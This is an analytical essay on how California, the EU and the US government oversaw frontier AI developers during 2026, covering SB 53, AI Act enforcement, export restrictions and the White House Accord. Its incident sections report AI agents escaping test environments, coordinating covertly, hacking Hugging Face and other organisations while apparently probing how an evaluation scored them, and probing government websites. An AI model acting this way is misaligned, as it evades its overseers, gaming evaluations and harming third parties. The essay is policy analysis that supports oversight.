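The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

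| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | The public | Before the company's duties begin, with later updates |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models (large developers) | California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
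| Report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable public authority | Within 24 hours |

Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking these rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Employees can sue a company that violates their whistleblower rights, and can recover legal fees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A member of the public who thinks a company has broken its promises can only complain to the Attorney General or the press.

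The Assembly analysis notes that the law sets no particular standard for the disclosures. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of this because it lets companies experiment with safety methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and that it leaves enforcement to news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

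In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which stricter rules would work. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, and public bodies are meant to verify what the companies claim.

Singer and colleagues find that verification still needs improvement. California needs more people and organisations that can assess models, and it must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also needs a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Officials must still make basic choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

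The report's contributors show how small this field is. One writer now works at Cal OES, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an advisory group member has joined OpenAI. Even so, the report's call for stronger verification does not obviously favour developers.

### The first alleged breach

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deceptive behavior or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

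OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on proxies because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

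The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. There was no public outcome by early December, so an outsider cannot tell whether officials rejected the complaint, settled it informally or never looked at it.

The dispute also shows a weakness in holding companies to promises they write themselves. It is much harder for the Attorney General to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate measures" than a promise to apply a specific safeguard at a specific risk level. If the state punishes broken promises without requiring detailed ones, the safest legal strategy is to promise less. Cal OES or the legislature could counter this by setting a minimum level of detail, which makes that choice in the Carnegie report more important than it may sound.

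### California turns to older laws

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A deputy director of Cal OES said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which is perhaps why the legal institute LawAI thinks it "far from clear" whether incident-reporting laws applied.

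OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, then asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). A reporting system that depends on companies volunteering their most embarrassing incidents will probably miss some of them.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both claims rest on older and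 broader law than SB 53.

These laws offer remedies that may matter more than fines. California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count them differently.

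The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

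### What the European Commission has done since August

The Commission has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

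It also has a formal complaints channel for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice problems early, but they depend on the developer for the model and may not want to offend it.

The Commission's known steps up to 4 December were all preliminary:

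| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August | The Commission asks all the main AI companies about their safety measures, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of released models |
| 9 October | Commissioner Henna Virkkunen convenes the panel of scientists that advises the EU AI Office |
| Mid-October | News outlets report that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents |
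| 6 November | The Commission sends both companies more specific questions |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings against both, possibly within the month |

In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had replied to the August requests and that officials were analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The October reports may describe a separate round of letters or partly overlap with the August one, since the subjects were much the same and neither Portuguese account of her remarks mentions a separate October round.

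It is also unclear how much legal force the October letters had. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Commission can either send a simple request or adopt a formal decision requiring an answer, and that it had not disclosed which it used. A formal decision would be better evidence of firm enforcement, because a company would find it harder to answer one vaguely.

In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Companies had been reporting incidents, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).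 She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been, and ten days later California gave a figure of more than 80 in its complaint. Two regulators with separate legal powers can learn from each other even when both are investigating the same company.

The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption looks weaker for the Hugging Face attack than for some other cases, because one of the two models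 involved was already public. No court has yet decided whether the exemption covers the escapes.

Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of the Bloomberg report, describes the proceedings as planned, so the Commission seems not to have opened them by 4 December. Cases can take years once opened. The Commission began investigating Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024, under the separate Digital Services Act, and announced its preliminary findings about 32 months later, on 3 December 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Meta could still respond before a final decision. Four months without a fine under the AI Act is therefore weak evidence of leniency.

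### Testing by agreement in the United States and the UK

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, depend on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on the models' risks. Later in 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

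Testers' access varies from test to test. They may only be able to give the finished model tasks, or they may also get a version without safeguards or confidential details of how the safeguards work. A tester who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. A few days of access just before release may also be too short to find an unfamiliar problem.

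Cooperation can get security flaws fixed quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had also given the UK institute non-public details of its safeguards. A regulator that could only make legal demands might have waited months for the same information.

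These agreements are weak because, emergency measures aside, neither body can compel a company that refuses. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not yet given the UK institute access to unreleased models, months after they had endorsed government testing at a summit at Bletchley Park. The government could complain but could not penalize them.

A company that declines testing may still lose some free expert advice and goodwill among officials. It may also have to explain itself to customers if the refusal becomes public, but no law requires either body to disclose which models it asked to test but could not. Refusals are therefore harder to see in published evaluations than cooperation is. The EU AI Office can also begin with a friendly request, but developers know that the Commission can follow a refusal with a demand.

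### Telling graduated enforcement from leniency

Virkkunen told journalists that the first actions are always requests for information, and that investigations can follow. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which regulators try persuasion first and keep penalties in reserve. Such an approach should produce few fines even when it works well, because most companies correct their conduct before penalties are needed.

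A lenient agency also imposes few fines, but it differs in how it treats companies that ignore a warning. Suppose two agencies each find 100 breaches and send 100 warnings.

| What happens next | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that fix the problem after a warning | 80 | 40 |
| Companies that do not | 20 | 60 |
| Formal proceedings | 20 | 2 |
| Companies that fix the problem during proceedings | 18 | 0 |
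| Fines | 2 | 2 |
| Breaches left uncorrected without a fine | 0 | 58 |

Both agencies would announce two fines, although Agency A is practising graduated enforcement and Agency B is mostly sending letters. An observer could not tell them apart by the number of fines alone, but could if they also knew how many breaches remained uncorrected.

An agency that escalates should also set deadlines, treat repeat offences more severely than first ones, and give reasons when it closes a case. It should treat similar conduct the same way at every company. An agency that keeps repeating the same polite request after evasive answers is probably relying on persuasion alone.

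On these criteria, both governments show some signs of escalation. Bonta moved from an investigation to a lawsuit in about two months, and one of his complaints was that OpenAI had not answered properly. The Commission went from general questions to specific ones and reportedly plans proceedings, which would be a further step. But both were responding to incidents that had made headlines around the world. It is much harder to judge how they treat a breach that attracts little attention. The nearest example, the Midas Project's complaint, has no known outcome.

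In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, signatories asked the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check providers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The ability to check claims may be the more useful of the two, since an agency cannot act against a breach it does not know about.

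### A deterrence calculation

A large maximum fine can still be a weak deterrent. Consider a hypothetical company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The maximum EU fine of 3% would be €600 million. Suppose that complying with a rule would delay a model's release and cost the company 1% of its turnover, or €200 million, and that a company that breaks the rule has a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine. The expected fine is

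0.05 × €600 million = €30 million

so breaking the rule costs €170 million less, on average, than complying with it. The two costs would be equal only if the chance of the fine rose to one in three, or if the fine rose to €4 billion, which is 20% of turnover.

Other losses can change the result, such as when the Commission orders the company to withdraw the model or customers leave. At a 5% chance of being caught, these losses would have to total €3.4 billion on top of the fine before compliance became cheaper. At a 20% chance, they would have to total only €400 million, so better detection can greatly reduce the penalty needed to make compliance the cheaper option.

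Graduated enforcement makes it harder for the regulator to deter breaches. Suppose the AI Office has a 20% chance of noticing a breach and responds to a first offence with an order to comply but no fine. Complying immediately costs a company the full €200 million from the delay, while waiting for an order has an expected cost of €40 million. Even if the Commission always added the maximum fine to the order, waiting would cost €160 million on average, which is still less than complying immediately. With that fine, the chance of detection would have to reach 25% for the two to cost the same.

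A regulator that wants to begin with persuasion should reserve it for companies that report their own mistakes or make honest ones, and should punish deliberate breaches the first time. It also needs a good chance of finding those breaches.

By the same calculation, SB 53 deters even less. If a delay costs a company $200 million, a $1 million penalty is too small to deter it even if punishment is certain. The Attorney General would have to prove 200 violations at the maximum rate to match the cost of the delay. Most disclosure duties cost far less than that, so the penalty may be enough to make a company publish a report, but it is unlikely by itself to make a company keep an expensive promise to postpone a release.

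These probabilities and delay costs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Companies also consider their reputation, private lawsuits and the harm their products might do, and some have delayed models without a regulator's order. The calculation covers only the incentives that fines create, which matter most for a company with few other reasons to be careful.

### Why there might be few sanctions

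A regulator might seldom punish anyone for four reasons, each of which would be supported by different evidence. Companies may be complying, the rules may be too new for cases to have finished, the agency may lack staff who can investigate, or the industry may have persuaded the agency's leaders not to act. More than one of these may be true.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Data that would help |
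|---|---|---|
| Companies comply | Independent checks find few breaches | Results of inspections of randomly chosen models and promises |
| The regime is new | Cases are moving forward, and sanctions increase as they finish | Opening dates, deadlines and the current stage of each case |
| The agency lacks staff | Complaints and company reports wait a long time, whichever company they concern | Number and skills of staff, vacancies, and waiting times |
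| The industry has captured the agency | Leaders drop cases that their own staff wanted to pursue, after pressure from companies | Staff recommendations, reasons for closing cases, and records of meetings with companies |

The newness of both laws explains much of the enforcement record so far, especially in the EU. A shortage of staff is another plausible cause. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In February 2026 Bonta said that his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His remark suggests that he thought the office needed more.

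There is little public evidence of capture in enforcement. Bonta's lawsuit is evidence against capture in his office, at least where OpenAI is concerned. The Commission's restraint is harder to interpret because its internal advice is confidential. If a leaked document showed that the AI Office's staff had recommended proceedings in August and that senior officials had refused after meeting a developer, the case for capture would be fairly strong. If they had instead refused after the Commission's own lawyers advised them about the testing exemption, that would suggest legal caution.

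Compliance is the easiest explanation to test. An agency could check whether developers had kept 20 promises chosen at random from their safety frameworks. If they had kept all 20, the overall share of broken promises would be unlikely to exceed about 14%. SB 53 requires no such checks, but an Illinois law will introduce yearly outside audits from 2028.

Cal OES will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027, according to the Reason Foundation. These should show roughly how often developers report problems, but without company names, readers will not be able to compare the reports with incidents that journalists or other regulators uncovered, or see whether officials treat one developer more gently than another. Cal OES could reduce that problem without naming anyone by stating how many incidents it first learned of from someone other than the developer and how many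 led to a referral to the Attorney General.

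## Oversight during the crises of 2026

Lawsuits and formal proceedings take months, but several times in 2026 officials had to respond to frontier AI within days or weeks. The US government cut off access to two models and then allowed it again, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and six technology companies promised the president that they would police themselves. Each event drew news coverage to AI and left officials needing help from the companies involved. Scholars of business and politics disagree about whether the publicity or the officials' reliance on the companies matters more.

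### Public attention and the need for help

Culpepper (2010) argued in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that companies lose influence over the rules that govern them as the public comes to care about those rules. His evidence came mainly from the law on corporate takeovers, a subject most voters ignore. Politicians tend to leave such subjects to expert committees, and companies often choose or supply the experts. Journalists also rely on businesspeople to explain the details.

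Once voters care about an issue, politicians can gain by taking it up, and reporters have a reason to learn how it works. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's research, gives the example of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Until then, conflicts of interest at accounting firms had been a dull technical matter. After the scandal, the firms could no longer settle the rules quietly, and Congress passed a strict auditing law in 2002. By the same logic, business influence should recover when attention moves elsewhere.

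Culpepper (2021) wrote in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that loud public conflict can divide an industry and let a government play companies off against one another. But a government that depends on particular companies for growth may protect them while attacking others. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with German carmakers.

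An emergency might strengthen companies instead, because officials need their help to end it. *Bank Rescue Schemes in Continental Europe* (Woll, 2014) compares how France and Germany rescued their banks in 2008–2009. French banks shared the burden, which saved public money and made the banks watch one another more closely. German banks failed to organise a joint response, so the government had to design an entirely public rescue. The government then tightened banking rules to avoid being so helpless again. Dependence during a crisis can therefore lead to stricter regulation afterwards.

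Reinke (2016) objected that governments did not have to wait for the banks and could impose punitive conditions on them. In a study of the US and British bailouts, Culpepper and Reinke found that a bank's ability to resist the government depended largely on where it earned its money. Large American banks could not defy their regulators because their future income depended on the US market. In Britain, one large bank that earned most of its revenue abroad blocked the government's preferred plan for the whole industry.

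If public attention influences officials most, they are likely to be tougher on AI developers while the public is watching and softer afterwards. If dependence on a developer influences them most, they are likely to give way during the emergency, when they need something that only that developer can supply.

### The June restrictions

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and chose to give it only to selected partners. A related model, Fable 5, had extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public.

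On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes a 30-day review for models that meet certain benchmarks, and says the government might keep those benchmarks classified. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

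| Date in 2026 | Action | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce bars Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence; Anthropic shuts both models off for everyone | Export-control rules |
| By 25 June | Two White House offices ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners that the government has approved; OpenAI agrees | None cited |
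| Late June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos again | Export-control rules |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Export-control rules |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after further government tests | None; the White House says no permission was necessary |

The government said it had acted on a warning from a trusted partner, which had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so its warning is hard to explain as a favour to the company. But the government still learned of the danger from a business rather than from its own testers.

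The Commerce Department's legal case was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but barred foreign nationals from every country.

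It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). Commerce could respond that a foreign rival might collect enough answers to train a similar model, a practice called distillation. However, its rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on these questions less likely.

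The order still led Anthropic to withdraw both models the same night. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees (Fortune, 2026). Like the large American banks in 2008, Anthropic depends too much on the US market to ignore a US department, even one with a weak legal argument.

OpenAI agreed to limit its next model's release at the Trump administration's request, without an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to The Information, Sam Altman told his staff that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment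 of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. That is plausible, although Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models.

### How the June restrictions ended

Commerce lifted the controls after more than two weeks of talks with Anthropic. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the company promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement. An unnamed source said Anthropic had added a safeguard against methods of bypassing Fable's protections and had already dealt with the weaknesses regulators had found.

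If the source is right, the government used its power to get a safer product and then lifted the restrictions. But the administration was also under pressure to lift them. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, warned publicly that the country was departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A technical repair and a campaign by the industry's allies both preceded the reversal, and either could explain it. Test results from before and after the repair would help distinguish between the two explanations.

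It is also hard to say who decided that GPT-5.6 was safe to release. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer officials' questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. But after a source said that the administration had approved the release, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that such decisions belong to the companies. If the model later contributed to a disaster, OpenAI could cite the government's tests in its defense, while officials could say that the release was the company's decision.

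The number of agencies made this worse. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes the two developers negotiating with many agencies that were sometimes at odds. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the June order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wanted CAISI to do it. Many people outside the industry would share OpenAI's reasonable preference for civilian scientists over an intelligence agency, but OpenAI also already had an agreement with CAISI, so its preference is weak evidence of its motives either way.

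### The critique of presidential regulation

The 2025 article *Presidential Regulation*, by the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, describes a similar style of government, in which presidents use their own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly contemplate. It traces the growth of this practice to deadlock in Congress, broad theories of presidential power, and courts that have become stricter with agencies but defer to presidents on foreign affairs. Presidents of both parties have regulated this way. Joe Biden, for example, used a law on defence production to set rules for AI developers.

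A president who regulates directly does not have to publish a proposal and invite comments, as an agency usually does, and faces less court review. Meyer and Sitaraman consider the results less transparent, less accountable and less stable than laws or ordinary agency rules. They also reject the argument that this is democratic because voters choose the president. A statute is a compromise among representatives from the whole country, whereas a president acting alone decides which experts and interest groups to hear, according to Jotwell's review of their article.

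*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies this criticism to the June restrictions, but it fits them imperfectly. Commerce relied on its own export rules, so by Meyer and Sitaraman's definition the Anthropic order looks more like an agency acting under a president's influence. The criticism fits the request to OpenAI no better, because the White House did not claim to be using any legal power.

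The substance of the criticism still holds. Commerce imposed the order by confidential letter, without public consultation, and lifted it 18 days later. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so an agency using them has much of the freedom that Meyer and Sitaraman worry about in a president.

Private decisions of this kind make capture harder to detect. When an agency invites comments on a proposed rule, researchers can compare what companies asked for with what the agency did. They can't do this for a private negotiation unless someone leaks its contents. But secrecy can also weaken companies. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS, and one policy adviser said developers seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

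### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it then moved to contain them.

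The victim therefore announced the attack four days before the developer realised it was responsible. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like the one in SB 53, does little when the developer does not know what its agents have done.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It published its technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks after it linked its agents to the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published theirs the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

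The public learned far more from these reports than it would have from a company statement. But outside investigators of such an attack need the developer's records, and METR and Redwood could not penalise OpenAI for what they found.

Officials with stronger powers became visibly involved later. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. California's lawsuit and the European Commission's detailed questions came in November.

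This sequence seems to support Culpepper's argument, since official pressure grew after the attack became a national story. The FTC's investigation is a partial exception because, according to press reports, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The attack may still have changed what the investigators looked for.

Attention to the attack on Hugging Face may also have encouraged other disclosures. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April. Anthropic might have disclosed these cases anyway, but the attack gave every developer a reason to search its own records.

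### Late notice of the Medicare portal breach

In a separate incident, the Australian government received late notice of a breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian privacy law generally requires an organisation to report a serious breach of personal data that it holds, but the organisation can only report a breach it has noticed. If an AI agent is responsible, its developer may learn of the breach first, and the affected country's government may then have to rely on a foreign company to tell it.

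The American arrangements do little to close this gap because they are not designed to warn a foreign health service. Developers send their SB 53 incident reports to California. Anthropic promised in June to report malicious use to the US government, but that promise came from a private settlement and covers only Anthropic.

Late notice also shows a limit of Culpepper's theory, because voters can pressure a government only over incidents they have heard about. A developer that discloses an incident late, for good or bad reasons, delays the public attention that might weaken its influence.

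### The White House Accord and its deadlines

By late September, AI safety was a major political issue. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and it had paused the training of its most capable models. If attention reliably produced tougher regulation, this would have been a likely time for it.

President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring describe its four layers of protection: internal controls on how models behave, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. The agreement says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Trump called the standards "morally binding", CBS News reported.

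The SI Force, which the president announced five days later, met the six companies on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), they agreed on these dates:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety;
- by the same day, it will announce how it plans to put the internal controls in place, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways;
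- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place;
- also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since an outsider can ask in January whether each company has an auditor. But CNA's account mentions no penalty for a company that misses a date. The strongest sanction may come from an older law, under which the FTC could try to sue a company for deception if it falsely told its customers that it had met the Accord's standards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the SI Force, would then be acting against a company whose cooperation his task force was relying on.

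The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to be in place, so an auditor that starts in December may have only the company's own policies to check against. The SI Force's report on AI risks is due around the start of February. It can record which companies met their deadlines, but there will have been little time to see whether the controls work.

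The Accord leaves much of the substance to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. An external auditor hired by the company it audits could have the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The meetings also carry a legal risk, because private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

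In the 3 December statement, members of the SI Force and the companies also responded to a recent worry about cryptography by repeating the government's assessment that discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but the public cannot tell how much of it came from government experts and how much from the companies that made the discoveries.

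Voters may bring about the stricter rules that officials did not adopt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in November in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Public attention might therefore affect policy mainly through elections, months after a crisis. It might also be too diffuse to improve oversight, since someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion about what an AI auditor should check.

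### The case for speed and the case for public rules

The administration has a reasonable argument for acting informally. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI and was "frozen" on the subject ahead of the midterms, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). A federal rule with public comment usually takes many months, while the letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. If Amazon's warning was as serious as officials believed, a slower response could have given criminals or foreign governments time to use the weakness.

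Informal measures are also easy to narrow or remove. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos before it lifted the controls completely, and a fixed legal ban might have been harder to adjust. Delay also had drawbacks. Axios reported that, by late June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best US models on cybersecurity. If that was true, a long restriction on American models might have done little except send customers to their competitors.

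The US government set a precedent in the financial crisis, when it often arranged deals with banks instead of issuing rules. *Transactional Administration* (2018), a law review article on government by deal, accepts that such deals can be necessary in an emergency, because laws on public comment, compensation and shareholders' rights would otherwise restrict what officials could do. It treats this as a reason to understand deals in some circumstances, not as a general defence of them.

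The strongest criticism concerns what happened after the emergency. The Center for American Progress says that the administration reportedly finished its framework for testing frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. It argues that officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when everyone else can have it, which amounts to licensing without a law. The need for speed can explain why Commerce held no public consultation before 12 June, but not why developers' customers and competitors still could not read the rules two months later.

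Secret discretion also allows favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or who holds back one company's release while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested, and does not claim that either has happened. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to designate it a supply-chain risk, so even a justified order against the company could look like revenge. The think tank concedes that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos.

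People with very different politics share parts of this criticism. The libertarian Cato Institute considers the shortage of known facts about the Anthropic order a rule-of-law problem and wants Congress to act. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the US approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that even AI executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation were asking for formal rules by late June.

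The executives' request does not show that they want strict rules, since a company can reasonably prefer a known burden to an unpredictable one. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, also told Axios that companies might try to game published benchmarks. Public rules would make favouritism easier to see, but they would not necessarily protect anyone.

### Control and dependence at the same time

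The June restrictions are good evidence that the US government can control frontier developers when it chooses to. It removed two of the world's most advanced models from the market in one evening and delayed a third with a request. These actions are hard to describe as the work of a captured government.

Officials depended much more on the companies when deciding whether to let the models back. They needed Anthropic to repair its safeguards and OpenAI's experts to answer their questions. They also wanted American companies to stay ahead of China's, so a long delay would have hurt the government as well as the companies. Culpepper's account, in which governments and important companies rely on each other, fits this better than a simple contest with one winner.

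Under the Accord, the government depends more on the companies than it did in June, when Commerce set a condition that Anthropic had to meet. The companies hire the auditors, run the controls and help to write the standards, and the government has announced no way to compel them. Federal policy became gentler between June and September while the incidents became more alarming, the opposite of what Culpepper's theory would suggest.

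That change does not prove that the industry captured the government, because the record so far fits three explanations. The investors' complaints in June may have persuaded the president to be gentler. He may also have preferred voluntary measures all along and seen Mythos as an exceptional threat to national security. Or officials may have decided that export controls could not address agents that escape during a developer's own tests, which can happen without any customer having access to the model.

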